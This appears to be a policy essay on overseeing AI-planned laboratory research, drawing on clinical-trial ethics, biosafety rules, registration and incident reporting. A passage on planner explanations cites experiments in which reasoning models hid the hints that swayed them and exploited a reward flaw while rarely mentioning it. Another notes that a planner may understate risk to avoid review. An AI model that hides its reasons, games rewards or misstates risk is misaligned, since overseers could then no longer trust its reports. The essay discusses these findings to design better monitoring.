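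Harm can build up in laboratories in the same way. A hundred experiments may each produce a spoonful of waste that is harmless on its own, but the last spoonful may react with what is already in the waste bottle. Small changes can also add up through selection. If a planner keeps the microbe variant that survives heat best, and each round improves survival by 5%, survival will have increased more than elevenfold after 50 rounds. A reviewer who compares each variant only with the previous one will never see a large change. Results can accumulate too, since several harmless measurements may together reveal how to make something dangerous.

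*Safe-SDL* lists part of this problem among its open questions. It argues that safety checks will have to cover whole research programmes once AI systems generate their own hypotheses, and that laboratories that share materials may create risks by combining operations that are safe separately. The framework already simulates the path of each operation and tracks stocks, so it could stop the waste bottle from overfilling, but it doesn't yet have a way to judge where a line of research is heading.

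Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to start afresh with every question, because a system with a lasting memory could more easily develop goals. Used as a guardrail, it would therefore approve the fiftieth variant as readily as the first, unless the question included the campaign's history. A reasonable compromise would be for ordinary software to store that history and attach it to each question, so that the AI system itself keeps no memory between questions.

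Because there are far too many possible sequences of steps to review in advance, it is more practical to limit the accumulated result. Staff can limit how far each new variant may differ from the original strain instead of from its immediate parent, cap the total amount of a substance as well as the amount per run, and require a fresh review when a campaign nears any of these limits. The limits work however the planner chooses its steps, so they suit a greedy planner, which has no long-term plan to inspect. With a long-horizon planner, reviewers can also examine the planned sequence and assess what the laboratory would contain at the end.

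## Ethics review when no human subject is enrolled

Limits on what a campaign may accumulate reduce the harm it can do, but they don't determine who must agree before it puts anyone at risk. In a clinical trial, an ethics board and each patient must agree. Most AI-planned campaigns enrol nobody, so the law usually requires neither approval, which is often fine. But a campaign can endanger people who never enrolled, and the rules that protect them are mostly written for experiments that a scientist describes before starting.

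### What a trial owes its patients

In the United States the ethics board is an institutional review board (IRB), and many of its duties come from the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the criteria for approval. The board must find that the study keeps risks to subjects as low as sound design allows, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that investigators will seek informed consent. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

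A patient considering the blood-pressure trial learns its purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and alternatives, and can leave at any time without penalty. Nobody can tell the patient which of the three arms they will be in or whether the trial will drop a dose, so they agree to all of these possibilities. This consent is meaningful because doctors can explain all three arms in a few minutes.

Ethicists usually also require equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that individual doctors can favor one arm as long as experts honestly disagree. Without equipoise, doctors would give some patients a treatment their profession believes is worse. Equipoise can disappear as data arrive, which is one reason for interim analyses.

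These duties can greatly change a trial's design. In the early 1980s Robert Bartlett and colleagues in Michigan tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborn babies with failing lungs. They expected most babies on ordinary treatment to die, so they used a design in which each result shifted the odds for the next baby towards the treatment that was doing better. The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got ordinary treatment and died. In total, eleven babies received ECMO and all survived, while only one received ordinary treatment.

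The design spared babies in the trial but produced weak evidence. Ignoring the shifting odds, if one of the twelve babies was going to die under either treatment, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be the only baby on ordinary treatment. Many doctors remained unconvinced. A British trial later assigned 92 babies to ordinary treatment and 93 to ECMO, and stopped early on its monitoring committee's advice when the advantage of ECMO was clear. Of the babies assigned to ordinary treatment, 54 died, compared with 30 of those assigned to ECMO.

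### What triggers the rules

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. The GPT-5 campaign involved no such person, nor do most campaigns on materials or code. But a campaign can be human-subjects research even if the team never meets a patient, for example if a planner chooses drugs to test on tumour samples labelled with patients' names. The same work usually would not be human-subjects research if the team had no way to identify the donors.

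Under drug law, review depends on a separate FDA definition of research, which Marshall University gives as an experiment that involves a test article, such as a drug, and at least one human subject. An American company that wants to give people an unapproved drug must generally file an application and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The company needs no such permission to have an AI planner design 10,000 drugs and test them in cells.

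The Common Rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether moods spread between people, and as a private company it had no obligation to follow the rule. An AI planner that kept redesigning a website in response to users' behaviour could run such experiments continuously without review by an ethics board.

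Two sections of the Common Rule deal with research whose later stages are unknown, and eCFR's *Title 45* lists both as current in June 2026. One allows agencies to fund a project before it has definite plans for human subjects, for example because those plans depend on purifying a compound first. The other covers projects that began with no intention of involving human subjects but later add them. In both cases an IRB normally has to approve the work before the first person takes part. The funder has to make sure that the project stops for review at a set point, but doesn't have to foresee the experiments. A campaign could follow the same model for other hazards, provided that somebody can tell when it has reached the point where review is required.

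### Experiments that only a laboratory may run

A failed recipe does not wrong anyone, so a campaign can drop the restrictions that exist only to protect patients. Bartlett shifted the odds of assignment toward the treatment that was doing better, but a planner can give the leading recipe and the baseline equal numbers of wells until it has measured the difference precisely. It can also test a recipe that everybody expects to fail, as a long-horizon planner sometimes should. In a clinical trial, these choices would mean continuing or starting a treatment that doctors knew to be worse.

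Copying trial ethics too closely could make campaigns less reliable. A rule that moved wells away from weaker recipes as early as possible would leave too little data on those recipes for a good comparison. The Michigan trial had the same problem, but its design was meant to spare babies the worse treatment, and that reason doesn't apply to wells.

### People who never enrolled

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox and died the following month. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus came from there, although the route it took remains disputed. Parker was not a subject of the laboratory's research. She had not consented to its risks and had no way to withdraw from them.

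An IRB would not have protected Parker, because the approval criteria in the HHS text concern risks to subjects. Under that text, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. So even if a campaign on a pathogen needed an IRB's approval, the board could give it without weighing the risk of an escape from the laboratory or misuse of the results.

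Individual consent can't fill this gap. Laboratory technicians know something about the work and may refuse it, perhaps harming their careers by doing so, but a laboratory can't ask everyone who lives nearby. If it had to, one refusal would stop the research. Remote experiments make consent harder still. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite analyses of commercial cloud laboratories, where someone in one jurisdiction can design an experiment for robots to carry out in another. The people at risk may then live under different laws from the people who chose the experiment.

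Instead of asking everyone, governments and institutions rely on reviewers and standing rules.

| Regime | What brings a campaign under it | What it examines | Can it cover experiments nobody has written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | Certain biological work at NIH-supported institutions | Organisms, procedures and containment | Yes, if the hazard depends on those |
| US policy on dangerous biological research | Federal funding and a possible dangerous outcome | The project, then its results as they arrive | Partly, if somebody notices the danger |
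| DNA synthesis screening | An order for DNA | The sequence and the customer | Yes, but one order at a time |
| Animal ethics committee | Live vertebrates in most publicly funded work | Species, numbers and procedures | Only within the approved procedures |
| Laboratory chemical rules | Employees who handle hazardous chemicals | The employer's safety plan | Yes, but usually with no outside reviewer |
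| EU AI Act | An AI system or model, with exemptions for research | The system or model | No, it does not review experiments |

### Biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee reviews potentially hazardous biological work. Under American rules, at least two of its members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the current NIH Guidelines apply to NIH-supported institutions that do research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. They therefore cover a mild bacterium with an added gene, but not a dangerous virus in its natural form.

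NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the current NIH Guidelines with a policy that would extend to all biohazards while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The draft covers laboratory work with a known or potential risk to human health if it involves toxins, prions, agents that cause human disease, or genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the Guidelines apply until a final policy replaces them.

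Committees generally approve a project by its organisms, the kind of modification and the level of containment. This works well for an AI planner when the hazard depends on those things. A committee could reasonably let a planner try 10,000 variants of a fluorescent protein in a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria, because no variant is likely to make the strain dangerous. It would have more trouble with a planner that designs proteins with new functions, because running the experiment may be the first way to learn whether a protein is toxic. The GPT-5 campaign would have needed little review, because the current Guidelines exempt most work with nucleic acids outside cells and viruses.

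### The American policy on dangerous biological research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy replaces one from 2024.

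*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier frameworks centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one centres on what the research could cause. That is an improvement for AI-planned campaigns, because a list of outcomes can apply to an organism that a planner has yet to design, which a list of pathogens can't include. However, the new framework's categories are broad, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that they will impede work on infectious disease.

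The policy also requires lead scientists to keep evaluating their research after it begins. If the work may meet the definition, they must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Because they have to judge the research as a whole, they could notice gradual changes that step-by-step review misses, such as a slow rise in a microbe's resistance to heat.

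This works only if somebody notices the dangerous work in time. A scientist who reads the results once a month may halt the campaign many rounds too late, and the policy allows penalties for failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous work. Applicants for funding must also attest in writing whether the proposed research meets the definition. If a planner will choose the experiments later, an applicant can attest honestly only after limiting what the planner may make, so the attestation in effect requires an approved region.

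The outside review is much slower than an AI planner. An independent body should assess borderline proposals within 90 days where practicable. After funding, an institutional panel of at least five members checks the work at least once a year.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Institutions with no federal funding do not have to follow it, but the U.S. Government strongly encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect later funding.

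Much of this is not yet in operation. CIDRAP reported that implementation would come in mid-November 2026, which is also the deadline for the list of foreign entities. Agencies have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own guidance. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced in July that NIH was working on implementation. An earlier suspension of federal funding for borderline research stays in force until the guidance and the new review bodies are ready.

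### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening suits a planner's speed better than the other reviews in the table. It also needs no advance plan, because it happens when the order arrives. But a supplier sees only its own orders, so it can miss a dangerous design that a customer has split between several companies, and a new design may not resemble anything in the database.

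Published accounts conflict on whether American rules require screening. Tomašev and colleagues write that a 2023 executive order and the Biosecurity Modernisation and Innovation Act, which they cite as a 2026 Senate measure, have mandated strict screening. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and in July 2026 Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still described screening between digital design and physical execution as largely voluntary. A campaign's overseers should probably not assume that a supplier has screened an order unless the supplier confirms it.

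A laboratory with its own DNA printer can avoid suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building security hardware into these machines so that they run only with a signed authorisation from a certified source. For cloud laboratories, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report a proposal for customer identity checks and a security consortium modelled on the gene-synthesis industry's self-regulation. Both would move the check to the point where a design becomes a physical object, a step a campaign has to go through however it arrived at the design.

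### Animals, chemicals and the EU AI Act

When a campaign uses animals, there are again subjects to protect from harm, but they can't consent. Animal ethics committees ask whether researchers could avoid using animals, use fewer or cause less suffering. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a planner optimising for efficiency might skip tests in cells and go straight to animals. Error control also becomes an ethical matter, because following up false leads uses animals. The 5% screen described earlier needed about seven follow-ups for each true effect. If each follow-up used 20 mice, the team would use about 140 mice per true effect, about 120 of them on false leads.

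An animal committee usually approves particular procedures and a maximum number of animals, so a planner could choose the order of the tests but not add new ones. American guidance allows a committee to adopt a policy under which certain changes, such as a different anaesthetic, need only a veterinarian's agreement. A laboratory could use the same arrangement for changes that a planner requests.

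American rules on laboratory chemicals protect private-sector employees regardless of who funds the research. The employer must write a safety plan that identifies which operations need prior approval. If a reaction yields a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous. This is a sensible default for an open-ended search, because nobody has to predict what the AI planner will make. But the employer both writes and applies the plan, and the rules do not protect neighbours.

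The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A planner that a university built only to run its own experiments would probably qualify. A general model such as GPT-5 does not become exempt just because a laboratory uses it, so its developer still has duties under the Act. Those duties concern the model, and no regulator reviews the next batch of experiments it proposes.

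### When AI adapts a trial in people

Some AI-planned campaigns do enrol people. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) draws on three clinical trials of phone apps whose algorithms learned from participants during the study. HeartSteps decided five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Oralytics decided twice a day whether to send a message about brushing teeth, and MiWaves decided twice a day whether to message young adults trying to cut down on cannabis.

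In such trials the algorithm counts as part of the treatment. The protocol must specify how it works, and researchers typically may not change its logic after launch. The algorithm may still update its estimates from new data under a rule in the protocol, because the board approved those updates as part of the treatment. The three teams could describe their algorithms fairly completely. MiWaves, for example, used a simple statistical model whose updates follow an exact formula.

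The ban on changes allows some exceptions. During the MiWaves pilot, the developers found that a bug made the algorithm misjudge the time of day. They fixed it, tested the new version, gave it a new version number and deployed it while the study was still running. But adding new tools, like those GPT-5 received before round 4, would count as changing the treatment, and the team would first need the ethics board's approval.

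Speed matters less than the range of options. If 100 people used HeartSteps for 90 days, it would make 45,000 decisions, more than the number of recipes in the GPT-5 campaign. An ethics board can still review them because each decision is whether or not to send a suggestion, and both choices are acceptable. If a language model wrote each message freely, the board would again face an open-ended set of options. It might then require a fixed library of messages, or a separate check on each message before it reached a participant.

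The Common Rule allows people to give "broad consent" to studies that nobody has designed yet, but only for storing and reusing their identifiable information and samples. They must receive a general description of the research, and they must usually also be told that they might have refused some of the studies had they known the details. Broad consent doesn't cover treatments, so people can't use it to agree in advance to whatever drug an AI planner selects later.

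Tomašev and colleagues leave human-subjects research out of their account of AI-run science, on the grounds that human experts would always drive such sensitive work. People designed and supervised the three app trials, but the algorithms chose what each participant received from day to day. It would be safer to plan for more trials like these than to assume AI planners won't be used in human trials.

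### Review in proportion to risk

Giving every campaign the full review of a clinical trial would waste effort on those that use only salts and sugars, and reviewers may soon have many more proposals to read. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI system could check low-risk studies that follow a standard template, and block those that lack proof of consent, fail to minimise harm or violate equipoise. Human committees would decide complex cases that raise sensitive moral questions. Software can easily detect a missing consent form, but equipoise is harder to check because it depends on whether experts honestly disagree, so that check probably belongs with the committee.

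The Common Rule has a quicker review process in which a single experienced reviewer can approve minor changes and some low-risk studies. Under the HHS text, only the full board can reject them, which protects researchers from one person's veto. An AI reviewer in a laboratory should instead be able to reject work but not approve it, because its mistaken approvals can do more harm than its mistaken rejections.

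Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and increase only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. Reversibility is probably the most useful of the three when hazards are unknown, because people can often judge it without knowing the probability of harm. For example, staff know that they can throw away a bad protein mixture but can't recall an escaped virus. As with safety records, the evidence of reliability has to come from similar work.

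Any such scheme depends on who assigns the risk level. A planner has an incentive to assign a low one if review slows progress towards its goal, and so does the team that wants the results. The American policy on dangerous research partly addresses this: the outside body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project is not dangerous. If four attestations were wrong, a random audit of a quarter of all attestations would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the four. A laboratory could audit the proposals that its own system classified as low-risk in the same way.

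### Whether the autonomy is necessary

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that science doesn't need autonomous AI. Hosseini doubts that these systems save money once development, environmental costs and the people who check the output are counted. Hosseini also doubts that they will do much about climate change, where the main shortage is of action rather than data, and isn't reassured by guardrails, because people can bypass them. Hosseini instead proposes "AI in the loop", where people plan the research and AI checks and strengthens it.

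In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is far more optimistic, expecting AI to make science faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and to investigate systems too complicated for people alone. But King also warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

The GPT-5 campaign partly supports each side. It found recipes that beat the published record, but the cost of $422 per gram covers only ingredients, not the six months of staff time, robots and computing used in the search. The campaign also can't show whether people with the same robots and a more modest AI assistant would have done as well.

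Hosseini's argument is too sweeping as a claim about all of science, since little is at stake ethically when a planner mixes sugars and salts. It is stronger as a question about a particular campaign. An ethics board has to ask whether a trial exposes its subjects to unnecessary risk, and the reviewers of a campaign on a dangerous virus could ask the same about the lab's neighbours. The team would then have to explain what it would gain by letting the planner choose each round rather than having a scientist choose with the planner's advice. If the gain is a few weeks, it is hard to see why the neighbours should bear any extra risk.

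## Registration, records and reporting of harm

The people who review a campaign, before it starts or between rounds, depend on what the team tells them. Trial sponsors have often left out bad news, so they now have to register trials publicly, report the results and quickly warn regulators about serious unexpected harm. Teams running campaigns have hardly any such duties, but their software can keep much fuller records than a hospital can.

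### Why trials have to report

In 1980 doctors in Nottingham, England, gave heart attack patients either lorcainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, or a placebo. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one in a placebo group of about the same size. The doctors attributed the difference to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and nobody published the result until 1993. By then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had found the same danger in two similar drugs, encainide and flecainide.

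If the doctors had listed their trial in a public register before enrolling anyone, other researchers could have asked what happened to it. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical ethics, has called for registration since 2008 and for results reporting since 2013, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. American law is slightly looser and lets sponsors of the trials it covers register up to 21 days after the first patient enrols.

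Registration shows only that a trial exists, so sponsors must also post summary results. In the United States, they must do so within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, which is roughly when staff measure the last patient's main outcome. This requirement addresses the problem of negative trials going unpublished.

Some harms need to be reported before the final results are in. If a patient in one hospital develops liver failure, the doctor may put it down to bad luck, and only someone who receives reports from every hospital can see that it has happened three times. Under international rules, a sponsor has seven days to tell regulators about a suspected drug reaction that is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. "Unexpected" has a fairly precise meaning because the sponsor keeps a document listing the drug's known reactions.

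These reporting deadlines mostly protect later patients and patients elsewhere. In the Rennes trial, the first man went to hospital on a Sunday evening, and the other five men in his group took their next dose the following morning. A seven-day deadline could not have prevented that. A campaign with ten-minute rounds would run 1,008 rounds in seven days, so it has to halt automatically before anyone reports the harm.

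### How well sponsors comply

Many sponsors don't report their results. FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. The agency can impose fines, but in these messages it asked for voluntary compliance.

The European figures are worse. STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* describes an analysis of 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had supplied more than 99% of the expected registration data, but reported results on time for fewer than half the trials and in full for only 42%. Some failures were minor, such as a missing plain-language summary, but other trials had no scientific summary at all or had redacted the data, according to Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting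 Requirements* (2026). National regulators throughout the EU can now penalise sponsors, but TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* leaves open when one of them will issue the first fine.

Registers also understate how much sponsors publish. In a sample of 200 global health trials, *Towards monitoring of global health research* found results in registries for 15% and journal articles for 65%. American companies do better with studies they promise when a drug is approved. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports that sponsors completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

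The gap between 99% and 42% probably comes from timing. A European sponsor fills in the registration data while applying for permission to run the trial. By the time the results are due, the trial is over and the sponsor needs nothing more from the register. A campaign's rules should therefore make the release of results automatic, or tie it to something the team still wants, such as laboratory time for its next campaign.

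### What a campaign log should contain

Record-keeping is probably the clinical trial safeguard that transfers best to AI-planned campaigns. Trial staff enter much of the record by hand while looking after patients, whereas a campaign's proposals, checks and robot commands already pass through software that can save each one as it happens. The laboratory needs most of the data anyway, and storing it takes little space. The recipes and readings from the 480 plates of the GPT-5 campaign come to roughly a million numbers, about as much data as a few phone photographs.

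| What to log | Example from the GPT-5 campaign | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal, including rejected ones | Surplus plate designs, some of which failed validation | How often the planner makes mistakes |
| The planner's version, tools and reading | Internet access and the Olsen preprint from round 4 | What could have influenced a choice |
| Materials | Reagent lot numbers, lysate batches, the new DNA template | Whether a gain came from the recipe |
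| What the machines did | Dispensing errors, actual incubation times | Whether recipes had equal treatment |
| Raw readings | Fluorescence before conversion to yield | Whether the calculated yields are right |
| Scoring rules and every change to them | Three ways of choosing among valid designs | Whether the team moved the target |
| Human decisions | Buying reagents, tightening the validation program | Who was responsible for what |

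Plates in the campaign generally stood still for 20 hours, but Smith and colleagues mention that some stood for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and others spent only six hours on a shaker. Shaking usually raises yields by letting in more oxygen, so an analyst without the incubation record could mistake the shaker's effect for the recipe's.

The two known flawed plates had both passed validation, and the paper's main text doesn't give the number of designs that failed it. A log of those rejected designs would give a much better estimate of the planner's own error rate.

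*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would not start an operation until it had saved the proposal and the decision to allow it. The software would also keep rejected proposals and distinguish between bad proposals, blocked proposals and device failures. Much of this is still a design. The current program stores commands and device events, but not yet the links that would show which event led to which.

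A complete list of commands can still be wrong about what happened, as in the dye-dilution case, where the video revealed the fault. The system that Delley and colleagues describe lets a reviewer see each line of code alongside the corresponding video and the history of every well. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that when an instrument discards data before storage, the log should record what was removed and why. They consider recording prompts and software calls a solved problem, but think it is still unsettled what a scientifically adequate record must contain.

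The planner should not be able to edit the log. The laboratory could also send an outside body a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The outside body could then detect a later change without having seen the data.

### What the planner writes about its reasons

GPT-5's notebook entries are useful as dated evidence of what it proposed. They show that it suggested nucleotide monophosphates (cheap building blocks for RNA), potassium phosphate and ribose before the team supplied the Olsen preprint, whose recipe depends on these ingredients. Smith and colleagues can therefore argue that GPT-5 anticipated part of that recipe.

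The notebook entries are much weaker evidence of why GPT-5 made a choice. For example, all six top recipes contain nicotinamide, but GPT-5 left it out of its ranked list of reagents to add. The idea may have come from the Olsen recipe, which also contains nicotinamide. Whatever reason the notebook gives, the log would show when a recipe first used nicotinamide, which would help to establish where the idea came from.

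Experiments on language models support this caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a second experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

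Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from planning laboratory work. But the UK AI Security Institute found that recent models are becoming harder to monitor, which gives little reason to trust newer planners' explanations more. AI-written reports can also contain simpler errors, such as the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Software could catch many of these errors if the log linked each number to its source.

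A good log also lets staff test an explanation. They could rerun the planner from the start of round 4, 20 times with the preprint and 20 times without it, and count how many of the proposed recipes contain nicotinamide. Nobody can do this with a human scientist, who can't forget having read a paper. The test requires the exact model version, instructions and data, so it can't be run if the developer withdraws the model. It also shows only what influenced the choice, not the reasoning that led to it.

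### Registering campaigns instead of hypotheses

ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. If each recipe needed its own entry, about twenty campaigns the size of GPT-5's would produce that many. Nobody would read them, and the team could not write them in advance, because the planner generates most of its recipes during the campaign.

The campaign is a better unit for registration. Before the first round, the team would register its aim, endpoint, approved region, planner, maximum number of experiments and planned end date. After the campaign, the team would add the number of candidates tested, the main results and the location of the log. The confirmatory run would have its own entry, naming the selected recipes and the baseline, because it is similar enough to a clinical trial for the ordinary registration rules to work.

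Registering each campaign helps reveal those that go unreported. Suppose a company runs 20 campaigns with no real improvement to find, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. The chance of at least one apparent success is 64%, and a reader who sees only that one can't tell that there were 19 others. The company could still obscure a disappointing campaign by abandoning it and registering the next attempt as a new one, so each entry should link to earlier campaigns with the same aim.

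Companies will object that a public log lets competitors learn what doesn't work without running the experiments themselves. Delaying release would partly answer this objection. But Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* found full-page redactions in the European trial register and concern that national authorities were not challenging sponsors enough. Someone outside the company should therefore approve each exception to disclosure and set its expiry date.

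This scheme works less well for campaigns run entirely on a computer, because a team can easily run a hundred and register only the best one. The company that supplies the model or the computing power could count the attempts, but customers may not want it to.

### Results that nobody should publish

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed the scoring in a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They published a warning but not a list of the new molecules.

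A laboratory campaign could find such a molecule by accident, and its log would be more dangerous than a paper because it would show others which failed attempts to avoid repeating. Publication therefore can't be the default. Clinical trials offer a partial model, since a regulator receives far more detail than the public. A trusted body could hold the full log of a hazardous campaign, while the public entry gives the campaign's general aim, who reviewed it and whether anyone was harmed.

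Zhang and colleagues propose releasing records in tiers. The first would contain simulators and cleaned-up records, and only the last would include permitted raw data from physical equipment. Simulated substitutes would replace restricted procedures, and each result would state its tier and limitations. Outsiders could then test the software but not check a hazardous finding itself, so the trusted body would need scientists who can do that. It would also need strong security, since it would hold the most dangerous logs from many laboratories.

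### Accidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. It removes names from reports before sharing the lessons, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

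Laboratories have had similar failures. A Texas Tech University student lost three fingers in an explosion in 2010, and the US Chemical Safety Board found that the university had not learned from earlier incidents. Safety advice collected by APLU, an association of public universities, includes the board's lesson that near misses help only if people document, track and communicate them. Ordinary laboratories have some shared sources, such as a searchable database of laboratory-acquired infections listed on UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* page.

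No equivalent for autonomous laboratories appears to be operating as of early December 2026. In February, *Safe-SDL* called for laboratories to share incidents and near misses. In August, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposed a central register of incidents and near misses in AI-enabled biology, together with standard conditions for stopping self-driving laboratories.

The official reporting schemes that took shape in 2026 cover AI models. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and assigned an official to design the process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). These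 rules have gaps even for models. When OpenAI agents breached the company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). A vessel that bursts because an AI planner chose a bad mixture would probably fall below it too. American employers must report deaths and hospital admissions among their workers, but the report need not mention that an AI system chose the experiment.

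A laboratory scheme could borrow the trial definition of "unexpected" if the software records a predicted outcome and a hazard limit before each run. Staff would then report any injury, any escape of material and any run that crossed its hazard limit, even if a safeguard prevented harm. They shouldn't have to report a result just because it was surprising. UC Santa Barbara's definition of a near miss includes an unexpected chemical reaction, which makes sense for routine work, but an open search might produce dozens of these reactions in a week.

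Software could also find near misses that nobody would have reported. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a camera-based AI system for a laboratory with three mobile robots. The system correctly identified possible safety hazards 88% of the time. Such a system can supplement staff reports, but it can't detect a wrong assumption about chemistry.

Lessons from reported harm could spread faster than in aviation, where a pilot has to read the warning. If one laboratory discovers that two reagents release a toxic gas when mixed, it could send out a rule that checking programs at other laboratories could load the same day. Ginkgo has already published its validation program, which other laboratories can reuse. Someone would have to test each shared rule first, because a mistaken one could halt many campaigns at once.

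The number of reports will depend partly on who receives them. GovAI suggests building on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses American laboratories that handle listed pathogens and toxins. According to IAPS's *Catching bugs*, that programme has suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s. Those powers are valuable after a serious accident, but they give laboratories a reason not to report near misses. It would probably be better to send mandatory accident reports to the regulator and voluntary near-miss reports to a separate body, as American aviation does.
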